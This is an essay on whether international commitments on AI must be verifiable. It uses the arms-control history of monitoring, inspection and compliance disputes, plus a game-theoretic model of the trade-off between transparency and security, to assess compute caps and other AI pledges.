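# Whether international commitments on AI must be verifiable

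## What it means to verify an international commitment

An international commitment is a government's promise to other governments to do something or refrain from it. Some commitments are legally binding treaties, and others are non-binding declarations. Verification means judging whether a government is keeping its promise, to a standard that the other parties accept. The term comes mainly from arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated for decades over satellites, data exchanges and inspectors as well as missiles. Human rights and climate treaties instead rely mostly on governments reporting on themselves and others commenting on the reports.

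Governments making promises about artificial intelligence (AI) can borrow from either tradition. Many people in arms control think a limit is not worth negotiating if nobody can check it. Whether that is right for AI depends partly on what "check" means, because people use the word for several different activities.

### Watching, judging, responding, arguing

Monitoring is gathering information about what a party does. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes it from verification, a judgment that governments make at the political level. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes a similar definition used by United Nations bodies, in which verification involves collecting and analysing information "in order to make a judgement as to whether a party is complying".

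Verifying a commitment requires monitoring, such as taking satellite photographs, and then deciding what the evidence shows, whether the treaty forbids it, and whether it matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 guide for the US Congress, calls this evaluation essentially political, because the evidence nearly always leaves some uncertainty and the treaty's wording often does too.

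Responding to a breach is another, separate step. A state can ask for an explanation, demand a correction, build up its own forces or leave the treaty, but good monitoring does not guarantee that it will do any of these. In the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts opposed treaties with Moscow because they expected the United States to detect Soviet cheating and then do nothing. Deep Cuts' *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* describes effective response as probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

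Parties can also dispute the evidence itself. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow had no neutral arbiter. Each side judged the other's compliance, and a joint commission met in private to discuss complaints. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) follows three such complaints, each with a different gap between monitoring, judging compliance and resolving the dispute.

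In the early 1980s the United States spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, and this one did neither. The radar was easy to monitor and clearly broke the treaty, though it had little military value. The Soviet Union denied the violation for years. It let three members of the US Congress visit in 1987 and agreed to dismantle the radar in 1989, when it wanted further treaties.

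The United States chose not to raise the second complaint formally. In 2007 Russia tested the RS-24, which was essentially an existing single-warhead missile fitted with several warheads. The START treaty of 1991 forbade adding warheads in this way, and the change arguably mattered a good deal, since it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have. Instead of objecting, the United States agreed with Russia that a red-painted box on the missile's container would mark it as a new type.

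The United States concluded that Russia had tested the 9M729 cruise missile beyond the 500-kilometre limit in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, but never gave Russia or the public the evidence for its central claim. Russia denied violating the treaty. The treaty's commission did not formally take up the matter until late 2016, three years after Washington first raised it, and the treaty ended in August 2019. The evidence satisfied the United States, but the two governments never agreed on the facts.

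### Ways of learning what a state does

States can learn about one another in several ways, ordered here by how much access each gives. More access does not always bring better evidence, since a satellite can reveal more than a guided tour.

A bare pledge gives others no access to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, contained no verification measures. A pledge shows what a government is willing to say in public and gives others a statement to hold it to, but provides no evidence of what the government does.

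Self-reporting is a party's own regular account of how it is carrying out a commitment. It can show what a government counts and which laws it has passed, and a false report at least creates a record that later evidence may contradict. Its weakness is that a party can leave things out. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. In practice, until 1991 the inspectors looked mostly at declared material in declared places. The discovery that year of Iraq's secret weapons programme showed how much a state could leave out of its declarations.

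In peer review, other parties or experts examine a party's report or conduct, then ask questions and make recommendations. Reviewers can notice that this year's figures contradict last year's, or that a government has set up a regulator without staff. They usually rely on information from the government and its critics, and they cannot force anyone to accept a recommendation.

Journalists, scientists, companies and other outsiders can provide data to the parties without it passing through the government under scrutiny. The most elaborate example is the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban, a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves and sound and sample the air for radioactive particles. An international centre shares the results with every signatory. The network can register a suspicious event, but determining whether an ambiguous event was a nuclear test may require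 a visit to the site. The treaty provides for such visits, but they cannot take place because it has never entered into force.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses to check on other states without their help. Treaties protect these means by requiring the parties not to interfere with them or hide things from them. Yet the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Technology and politics* points out that the treaties of the 1970s never defined the term. American officials did not want to reveal their more sensitive systems, and feared that a partial list would leave the rest unprotected.

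These tools are good at counting large objects outdoors. *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, put the resolution of the best American satellites at roughly six inches to a foot from 100 miles up, enough to count missile silos and submarines. Photographs could not show what was under a roof, though infrared sensors gave some hint of activity inside. Few countries can afford these tools, so most depend on allies or international organisations.

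Inspection is access by outsiders to a party's sites, records or equipment in order to check compliance. It takes several forms:

- routine visits to declared sites, often at short notice
- permanent posts outside a factory
- visits to watch the destruction of a weapon
- "challenge" inspections at places where forbidden items are not supposed to be

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side up to ten inspections a year at sites with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. Inspectors can establish facts that satellites cannot, such as how many warheads a given missile carries. But they see only the places they are allowed to enter, and only while they are there. The conclusion to SIPRI's 1985 book on verification treats it as self-evident that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory, and presents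 routine monitoring of declared sites as the most promising approach.

After dismantling its nuclear weapons, South Africa gave the IAEA unusually broad access, "any time, anywhere". Because the government wanted others to believe it had disarmed, the agency was able to reconstruct the old programme and check that nothing was missing.

Arms control treaties combine these methods. Each side hands over data about its weapons, and satellites and inspectors check samples of it. Mayhew and colleagues write that no single measure is a "golden key".

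### How sure is sure enough

Specialists treat verification as a matter of degree. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that verification experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied something unattainable. They spoke instead of the "adequacy" of verification, and graded their confidence in it on five levels from high to very low. In *Letter From President Nixon*, Nixon told his chief arms negotiator in 1969 that any limits must "meet the test of verifiability", but that he did not expect 100 percent assurance and would accept a reasonable margin of uncertainty.

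The standard of the 1970s was "adequate verification". The United States called a treaty adequately verifiable if it had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the danger. A militarily significant violation is one large enough to threaten the other side's security. In Milburn and Watman's version, the chance of timely discovery need only be high enough to deter a significant violation.

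A new weapon passes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American intelligence could watch all but the first. If it had a 50 percent chance of detecting the weapon at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. This calculation assumes the stages are independent, which probably makes the figure too low, since a state that hides its tests well is likely to hide its factories well too. Still, it shows why long, visible projects are easier to police than short ones: they give more chances for detection.

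Officials under President Reagan thought "adequate verification" was too lax a standard and asked for "effective verification". They also wanted to catch militarily insignificant violations, because a government that freely broke minor rules did political damage. The Krasnoyarsk radar is the kind of violation they had in mind.

Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator and adviser in that administration, gave the effective standard its best-known wording. Under his wording, if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should detect it early enough "to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This standard is hard to distinguish from the older adequate standard, which also depended on military significance. The Congressional Research Service likewise found the two quite similar in practice. When Nitze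 defended the INF Treaty before the Senate in 1988, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

According to SIPRI, the quarrel was really about military doctrine. People could tolerate small undetected violations if they thought small advantages were meaningless, but not if they thought them useful.

The test that survived is American and demanding. According to Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* (2001), Washington calls a treaty verifiable only if it can expect, with "a high level of confidence", to detect a breach before it becomes a serious military danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) was still using Nitze's definition to defend New START, which has since expired. The test sets a probability of detection, a threshold of harm and a deadline, and a commitment can fail on any of the three.

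### One AI promise in three versions

Most current AI models come from a training run, a computing process that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well on a large body of data. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips in data centres for weeks or months. Some people who want treaties on AI start with chips and electricity because these are physical. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, drew on nuclear experience for lessons on AI development at this scale, and warned that even if states agreed on rules, the difficulty of checking compliance might make a treaty infeasible.

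A discrete AI risk is tied to an identifiable act or system, such as a single prohibited training run that produces a model able to help its users make a biological weapon. A diffuse risk builds up from many actors' individually small or lawful uses of AI. For example, thousands of employers, banks and public offices could each let AI make more of their decisions, without any of them breaking a rule, until people have little say over matters that shape their lives.

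Now take one promise, "we will keep AI under human control", and write it three ways.

Under a cap on training computation, each party might promise that nobody on its territory will use more than, say, 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice manages 40 percent of that, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching the cap would therefore take roughly 2.9 million chip-days, or some 32,000 chips running for three months. This makes the evidence needed fairly definite: how many chips a country has, where they are, what they ran and for how long. Satellites may find the buildings and their power lines, but they will not show whether the chips inside are training one huge model or answering millions of customers, so the other parties would need records from the chips or access to the site.

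SIPRI observed that total bans are easier to verify than partial limits. A cap on computation is a partial limit, so the same chips in the same building can lawfully be used for almost anything below it. Even so, a breach would happen at a specific place and time and have a definite size.

Under a **duty to test before release**, each party promises that no company under its authority will release a model without first testing it for dangerous abilities. The number of chips hardly matters for checking this promise. Anyone can see when a model came out, but checking whether a test came first depends on records that the company holds and the government can report on. It is harder to check whether the test was any good, because a company can run a weak test and record it correctly. Expert reviewers could read the methods and, with access to the model, repeat the test. Completeness is again a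 problem, because a model that a company uses only internally may never appear on any list, and the promise as worded does not cover it.

Under a duty to protect human agency, each party promises to make sure that people keep meaningful control over decisions that affect them. Inspecting every data centre in a country would reveal very little about whether it had kept this promise. The evidence might instead include laws on the right to appeal to a human being, figures on how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendation, court cases, and surveys repeated over several years. Much of it would come from the government, and some from researchers and campaign groups.

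The agency duty has no agreed line between keeping the promise and breaking it. Nobody has said how much lost control would count as significant, or by what date another government would need to know. Nitze told the Senate that his confidence in the INF Treaty rested partly on the clarity of its text, and the Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* likewise argues that verifiers must be able to tell whether an action they detect is permitted. A narrower duty, such as requiring a human to review every refusal of a public benefit, would be much easier to check, but it would cover only a small part of the original promise.

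## The argument that only verifiable limits are worth negotiating

A negotiator who accepts the verifiability precondition would keep the cap on training computation, might keep the narrow duty about refused benefits, and would drop the broad promise to protect human agency. The precondition is the claim that only limits whose observance others can check are worth negotiating. People tend to state it as a rule and leave the reasoning out. The reasoning has five premises:

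1. Reciprocity: a state's restraint is worth its cost only if its rival shows restraint too.
2. Temptation: a state that breaks the limit in secret gains by it.
3. Detection: without agreed checks, the other side will not find out in time.
4. Response: when a state detects a violation, it responds in a way that deters cheating.
5. False security: an unchecked limit is worse than no limit, because it binds only the honest.

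The conclusion is that a limit nobody can check is not worth negotiating.

The premises about reciprocity, temptation and detection are enough to predict that an unverified limit will not hold. If a rival can gain by cheating and nobody will notice, it will probably cheat. The honest side can foresee this, so it stops complying or never starts. The response premise is needed to show that verification would make a difference. If governments discover violations and do nothing, a verified limit fails in much the same way as an unverified one.

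A limit can be worth negotiating even if it will not last. It might hold for five years before somebody cheats, or slow a rival down for a while. The argument that a limit is not worth negotiating because it will not hold therefore depends on the false-security premise, that the honest side would be better off with no limit.

Whether an unverifiable limit is worth having depends on how much a state loses if it complies and its rival cheats. Suppose that, compared with having no limit, a state gains 10 if both sides comply and loses 15 if only it does. If it thinks its rival will comply with probability *p*, the unverifiable limit is worth 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.6. If the loss is only 5, *p* needs to be above one third. If it is 90, *p* needs to be above 0.9. False security is therefore a serious worry about a ban on nuclear weapons, but much less so about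 a limit where being cheated does little harm. In *Arms inspection*, Finkelstein (1962) likewise asked whether the consequences of having no agreement are better or worse than those of an imperfect one.

### Control first or disarmament first

American governments held a version of the precondition from the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority to take over dangerous atomic activities in stages. The United States would give up national control only as each stage took effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and enforcement methods afterwards. According to SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, Washington thought promises without controls were empty, while Moscow thought controls without disarmament were espionage. A Soviet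 ambassador later compared the talks to quarrelling over how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI gives the obvious American answer, that shooting the bear is a waste of time if the skin will rot.

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin changed the terms of this argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by defining arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, less violent or less costly to prepare for. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) complain that analysts readily quote this definition but don't apply it.

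Anyone who traces the precondition back to that book will find a milder view there. Nancy Gallagher's *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* describes how Schelling, Halperin and the strategists around them dropped the earlier American demand that intrusive inspection be shown to work before any limit took effect. For modest agreements, they accepted "adequate" verification by a state's own satellites and sensors. Schelling and Halperin also saw compliance as further negotiation rather than law enforcement. The parties would negotiate over what the rules meant, whether somebody had broken them and why, and what would happen if the violation continued.

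In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) accepted reciprocity entirely. He wrote that two enemies' common interest in avoiding war did not depend on trust, and that pretending to trust each other might even get in the way. But he doubted that restraint always needed agreed checks. His main example was the moratorium on nuclear tests that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had observed since 1958, which had no detailed text and no rights of inspection. Schelling admitted that Americans could not be sure the Soviet Union was keeping it, but thought it probably was, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. Each side expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and he thought this expectation was the main sanction behind any arms control agreement, signed or not.

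The moratorium ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed. Inspectors would not have prevented this, because the Soviet Union resumed openly. But a large series of tests takes months to prepare, and a side that prepares in secret while the other waits gains an advantage. The moratorium is therefore decent evidence that an unchecked limit can hold between enemies for about three years, but it gives little reason to think one can hold for long.

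Schelling also thought that, to last, unwritten limits must be simple and obvious, like a frontier or a total ban, because neither side can convey fine distinctions through its behaviour alone. A halt to all tests was therefore more likely to survive than a halt to tests above a certain size. By that standard, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would make a poor informal limit, because nothing distinguishes that number from those near it.

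### What happens after detection

Fred Iklé challenged a different part of the argument. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), written for the RAND Corporation, he considered the possibility that the risk of detection alone would not deter a potential violator, who must also fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He developed the point in "After Detection—What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961), which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

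Iklé considered how an injured country could respond to a violation. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might worry a cautious violator but not an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect its other policies. That left military measures. The country could restore the balance that would have existed without the treaty, for example by building the weapons it had given up. Iklé thought this deterred very little, since a cheat gained if undetected and was no worse off if caught.

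To deter cheating, the injured country would have to do more than restore the balance, by spending more on defence than before and accepting a sharper arms race. Potential violators would also have to believe in advance that it was willing to do this. Iklé doubted that democracies would manage it.

His argument supports the precondition less strongly than people who quote him assume. On his account, detection is at most necessary and far from sufficient. His argument also suggests that inspection and response can partly substitute for each other. A state known to respond forcefully can tolerate a lower chance of catching any one violation, but even excellent inspectors are of little use to a state that never responds.

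Roberts asked how well Iklé's pessimism had held up after forty years. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with standing commissions to handle complaints, which Iklé had not foreseen, and the United Nations Security Council had become a court of last resort. But Roberts also found that in a treaty with many parties, one party's cheating may threaten only a few of the others, a difficulty that hardly arose between two superpowers. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian states cared little about Iraq. The parties must also believe the evidence, and by 2001 many American allies doubted Washington's. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had failed to persuade them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons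 in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts added that some allies may have found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

### Three inspections or seven

The most famous failure to agree on verification was over a small number of on-site inspections. In the early 1960s, seismographs could detect an underground nuclear test from far away but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union each year, but the Soviet Union thought the inspectors would spy.

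The two sides moved closer in the weeks after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 19 December, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year. In his reply, released in January 1963, Kennedy welcomed the principle. He called inspections essential to a reliable agreement, and said this was not just because Congress was concerned.

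The two governments disagreed about where the Soviet number came from. At the disarmament conference in Geneva, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, said that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told him in New York that three inspections would be acceptable. Washington asked Dean for his version, and *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) sets out the claim he had to answer. William Foster, who led the American side, told the conference on 1 March that Dean had suggested no such figure. He said the test ban had come up only briefly and in general terms when Dean and Kuznetsov met on 30 October (State Department, *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*).

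If Khrushchev believed that three was an American figure, he would have thought he was accepting an offer, and any higher number afterward would have looked like bad faith. But he did not need Dean to suggest three. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, published that March, noted that the Soviet Union had already proposed three inspections between 1959 and 1961.

The American number changed more. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* records that official policy was ten inspections a year, that Foster had hinted to Kuznetsov at a compromise, and that Foster thought six would be enough. The Harvard Crimson reported that the public figure fell from 10–12 to 10 and then to 7 within weeks. Better seismology may explain part of the fall, but it is unlikely that scientists learned enough between January and March to explain all of it.

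Private talks began in January and ran to ten meetings. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on them, the Soviet side broke them off on 31 January and moved the subject back to Geneva. That spring Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, tried again with a joint message to Khrushchev. The message, given in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called the gap between three and seven inspections a year "real and substantial" but said it "should not be impossible to resolve". The two sides were already fairly close on another means of verification, automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. According to an April press report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the two Western ambassadors in Moscow offered a total of about 30 inspections over seven years. That is a little over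 four a year, so the gap may have shrunk to one or two. Khrushchev had just hinted that he might withdraw even his existing offer.

Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what AI negotiators can learn from arms control, points out that no seismologist had produced either number, three or seven inspections a year. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would give them a 10 percent chance of reaching any particular tremor, and three visits about 4 percent. If the Soviet Union hid three tests in a year, inspectors would have roughly a 27 percent chance of visiting at least one of them with seven inspections and 12 percent with three. In practice, they would have picked the most suspicious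 tremors and done better. Even so, there is no technical threshold between three and seven at which the number of inspections becomes safe.

In July the American envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow and reported that Khrushchev was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to another State Department *Editorial Note*. The three governments had sought a comprehensive ban for years but settled for this narrower one (National Security Archive, 2003), and they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. The treaty included no right of inspection, because the parties could look for such tests with their own instruments. Both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years.

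A supporter of the precondition can be content with this outcome, since the negotiators dropped what they could not agree how to check and got a treaty on the rest. A critic will reply that they lost the more valuable ban over a handful of inspections a year. That probably overstates how close the two sides were. Daley notes that they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so agreeing on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. Still, it is fair to say that the number of inspections became the public reason the talks failed, even though no measurement showed that they had to fail.

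### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher's history of American arms control helps explain the episode. She finds that how much verification is enough depends on political beliefs that technical analysis cannot settle, such as what the other side intends and how useful nuclear weapons are. Daley restates her conclusion as a rule that the standard of adequate verification is a political settlement. The detection limits of instruments and the costs of evasion rule out some positions, and governments choose among the rest.

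American policymakers have chosen different standards of verification at different times. In the early 1950s a State Department committee under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer recommended verification that could detect major violations without demanding more openness than the Soviet Union would tolerate. American officials in that decade mostly wanted nearly foolproof verification. Schelling's circle later introduced the "adequate" standard, which the Reagan administration replaced with "effective" verification. Although the two definitions are similar, Gallagher considers the Reagan standard much more stringent, and Reagan's officials did demand far more access.

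If people choose the standard for verification, opponents of a treaty can raise it until the other side refuses. Gallagher describes this happening in the Reagan administration. Officials such as Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger wanted negotiations only for public relations, and insisted on terms that would sound reasonable at home but be unacceptable in Moscow. They were confident that Soviet leaders would never allow inspectors on their soil. Reagan also demanded inspections, but he hoped the Soviet Union would agree, because he thought it might fear falling behind in the arms race more than it disliked inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted inspectors by the time Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and repeated his favourite Russian proverb, "trust, but verify". The proverb suited both sides of the administration, because it doesn't specify how much verification is enough.

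SIPRI gives two more cases. In the first round of strategic arms talks, Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, later wrote that Nixon must have known the demand had little chance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable. Other analysts made a strong case that states could verify one quite well, and one study concluded that many of the officials involved opposed the idea of a ban. It is also unclear whether the US government wanted the access it kept asking for. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would welcome Soviet colonels into its secret workshops.

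The United States continued to raise this objection after the Cold War, against a protocol on biological weapons in 2001 and against the treaty on weapons in space that Russia and China proposed in 2008. But in 2004 the Bush administration decided that nobody could effectively verify a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, and in 2006 it proposed such a ban anyway. The proposal had no verification measures, so the administration was willing to waive the requirement for a treaty it liked, even though it found the requirement persuasive elsewhere.

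Finkelstein noticed in 1962 that inspection is a convenient subject for disagreement. Serious talks about which weapons to limit might reveal a government's strategic worries, whereas an argument over inspection stays fairly abstract. He suspected that both superpowers had at times argued about inspection because they were unwilling to bargain over weapons.

Daley expects the same contest over any AI agreement based on a compute threshold. Somebody has to decide how large an undeclared training run the parties must be able to detect, with what probability and how quickly, and how to count a run that a company splits between several sites. Any answer leaves some conceivable evasion uncovered, and an opponent can present that gap as proof that the whole agreement is unverifiable.

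Still, some of the uncertainty is dangerous, and people who raise it are often sincere. SIPRI gave examples of posturing, but thought the great majority of proposals raised genuine concerns about verifiability. The test ban raised one because a country can muffle the seismic signal of a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and supporters assumed it would be very hard, but neither had the facts about geology and construction needed to settle the question. Schelling, who did not oppose informal limits, saw the discovery of this problem as typical. Even if scientists solved it, he expected somebody to find another the next year.

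States also sign treaties and cheat on them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) cites Germany and Japan, which broke their commitments between the world wars in search of an advantage. A hidden violation matters more as limits get tighter. A rival's few secret missiles make little difference to a country that has a thousand, but a large difference to one that has given up all of its own. Schelling used this point to argue against total disarmament. A government can therefore reasonably ask for stricter verification of a deep cut than of a shallow one, and doing so is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

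It is hard for outsiders to tell the two kinds of objection apart. Daley suggests testing the doubts before positions harden. The parties would agree on which evasions to consider, have independent teams try them, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping the methods secret. The Group of Scientific Experts is a partial precedent. It spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the 1996 test ban treaty. AI negotiators would have to work much faster. Testing also cannot determine how much risk a government should accept, but it would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close.

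### When the other side has cheated before

The strongest supporters of the false-security premise tend to be people who expect one side to do most of the cheating. A recent example is Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official who is now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, he writes that the Soviet Union exploited an American "penchant to comply" by cheating while the United States kept its word, and that Russia's record is hardly better. He also argues that the 1972 treaty on missile defences created a false hope. American officials expected it to remove the Soviet Union's reason to build up its offensive missiles, but the largest build-up came afterwards.

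Critics also worry that a treaty makes the honest side careless. In the 1970s the Committee on the Present Danger, a group of American hawks, said that Moscow was using arms control to "lull" the West while it gained nuclear superiority. Senator Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming later complained that even the debate about Soviet violations had become a distraction, because people were quibbling over legal details instead of asking what two decades of arms control had done to American defences.

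Trachtenberg's argument does not really depend on verification. He thinks China and Russia want to overturn the international order and the United States wants to preserve it, so even with perfect inspection they would have no common interest for a treaty to protect. He stresses two violations most, of the INF Treaty and of the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights. Washington detected both, and he complains that it was slow to call them out. This is the problem Iklé raised, and it is more a reason to doubt the response premise than the detection premise.

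Egel and Vaynman use the same history to answer the claim about cheating. The Soviet Union broke the SALT II agreement by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and by encrypting test data it was supposed to share. It broke the missile-defence treaty with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Many Americans wanted to leave both agreements, or at least settle the violations before signing anything else. Instead, the two governments negotiated the INF Treaty and then START while the complaints were still open, and the Soviet Union dealt with the complaints only in 1989. Cheating also did not spread as people had feared. Neither Syria's use of chemical weapons nor North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty set off a wave of imitators.

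This is good evidence that past cheating need not prevent later agreements, but weaker evidence that cheating does not matter. The INF Treaty and START had far more inspection than the agreements before them, so a believer in the precondition can say that Washington learned from the cheating and insisted on better checks. Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about secrecy in the mid-1980s, which helped, as Egel and Vaynman themselves note. Alex Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that governments must be willing to make a deal before the question of enforcing it arises, and he does not see that willingness today in Washington, Moscow or Beijing. Trachtenberg would agree about the present but, unlike Weisiger, thinks it cannot change while Russia and China keep their current aims.

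Egel and Vaynman reply more directly to the false-security premise, arguing that a treaty can be worth keeping even while one party is breaking it. The United States had doubted Russia's compliance with Open Skies since at least 2010, but in 2014 it still relied on information from the treaty's flights to respond to Russian activities in Ukraine. It could show this information to allies and opponents without exposing its own intelligence sources. It lost access to such information when it left the treaty. The complying side was better off with a treaty that its rival was breaking than with no treaty. But Open Skies was a treaty about observation, so the benefit came from the access it granted, which a bare pledge would not have provided.

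## How much checking a deal needs and what checking gives away

Governments are reluctant to give another country access to their territory, partly because that access is useful for more than checking a treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a theory around this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arms races cost both sides money, and two rivals could in principle agree to end up in the same relative position for less. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for why they don't, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors go wherever they like.

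Their own explanation is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also expose secrets a rival could exploit. The CIA reported as early as 1951 that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also give away more American secrets.

### A deal without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, states A and B bargain repeatedly over the same disputed issues. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly action against it, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If B accepts the offer, it decides whether to invest secretly in arms. An investment that succeeds makes B stronger, everyone finds out, and A has to offer more from then on. Without a deal, B invests whenever it can, and A either tolerates this or acts to stop it.

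A deal saves both sides these costs. B promises not to arm and A makes better offers in return. If A catches B cheating, both go back to what they would have done with no deal. When A relies only on its own satellites and spies, the two sides can sustain such a deal if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The symbols mean:

- τ (tau): the chance that A detects B's cheating in a given period
- λ (lambda): the chance that B's cheating succeeds in that period, leaving it newly armed
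- G: how much better off B is if it succeeds than if A catches and punishes it
- S: the surplus from the deal, meaning the value the two sides save by avoiding arming and conflict
- k: what it costs B to invest in arms for one period
- δ (delta): the weight the states put on the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1

The right side is B's temptation: the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The left side is what B risks. A can offer B at most S as a reward for complying, and B loses that reward if its cheating succeeds and so becomes public, or if it fails and A detects it. B keeps the reward only if its cheating fails and nobody notices. Solving for τ gives the least monitoring that will do:

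τ ≥ [(δλG − k)/(δS) − λ] / (1 − λ)

If δ is 0.95, S is 2 and k is 0.1, the required chance of detection varies greatly with the other two numbers.

| Chance that cheating succeeds (λ) | Cheater's gain (G) | Temptation (right side) | Detection needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.85 | about 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.80 | about 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.28 | none |

In the first case A can miss cheating two times out of three and the deal still holds. Doubling the speed at which B can arm makes near-certain detection necessary. In the last case B risks losing 0.38 even if A watches nothing, because success would reveal the cheating anyway, and that is more than the 0.28 it hopes to gain. (The numbers only illustrate the inequality. In the full model S and G depend on the same underlying payoffs, so one could not usually change G and leave S at 2.)

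The need for verification therefore depends on the temptation to cheat. Negotiators have to ask how much a cheat would gain, and how fast, as well as whether a limit is verifiable. As Schelling pointed out, hidden weapons matter more under tight limits, so a tighter limit raises G and requires more monitoring.

In this model, merely going back to the situation before a treaty can deter cheating, because a cheat that is caught loses its share of the surplus. Iklé's complaint that this deters very little fits agreements where S is small and the cheat has little to lose.

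### What inspectors learn besides compliance

If A's own monitoring is too weak, B can raise τ by opening itself to inspection. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learn nothing of military use except whether B is arming, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation, and the monitoring need not be perfect.

This result depends on the assumption that periods are short, so that A can react before B has armed much. If λ is 0.4 and G is 5.5 in the example above, the temptation is 1.99 and the most B can lose is 1.90, so even certain detection would not be enough. Warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on, which Nitze's standard also required.

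Inspectors usually do learn other things. They may see how well B guards a base, where it keeps its aircraft or how little ammunition it has. This improves A's prospects in a conflict, and A may prefer to use what it has learned rather than keep the deal. An inspected deal therefore has to meet a second condition:

1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W is what A would get from a conflict that began while B was open to inspectors, N is what B would get once newly armed, and V is what B would get with no deal. The left side adds the value of the current period, what A could get by exploiting its access, and what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute, now and in the future. If the left side is larger, no offer will satisfy both states.

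The payoffs behind the first row of the table show how the two conditions interact. The total value is 20 and each side expects 9 from a conflict, so S is 2. B expects 14 once armed, so G is 5. The second condition then allows inspection to raise A's conflict payoff from 9 to at most about 10.1.

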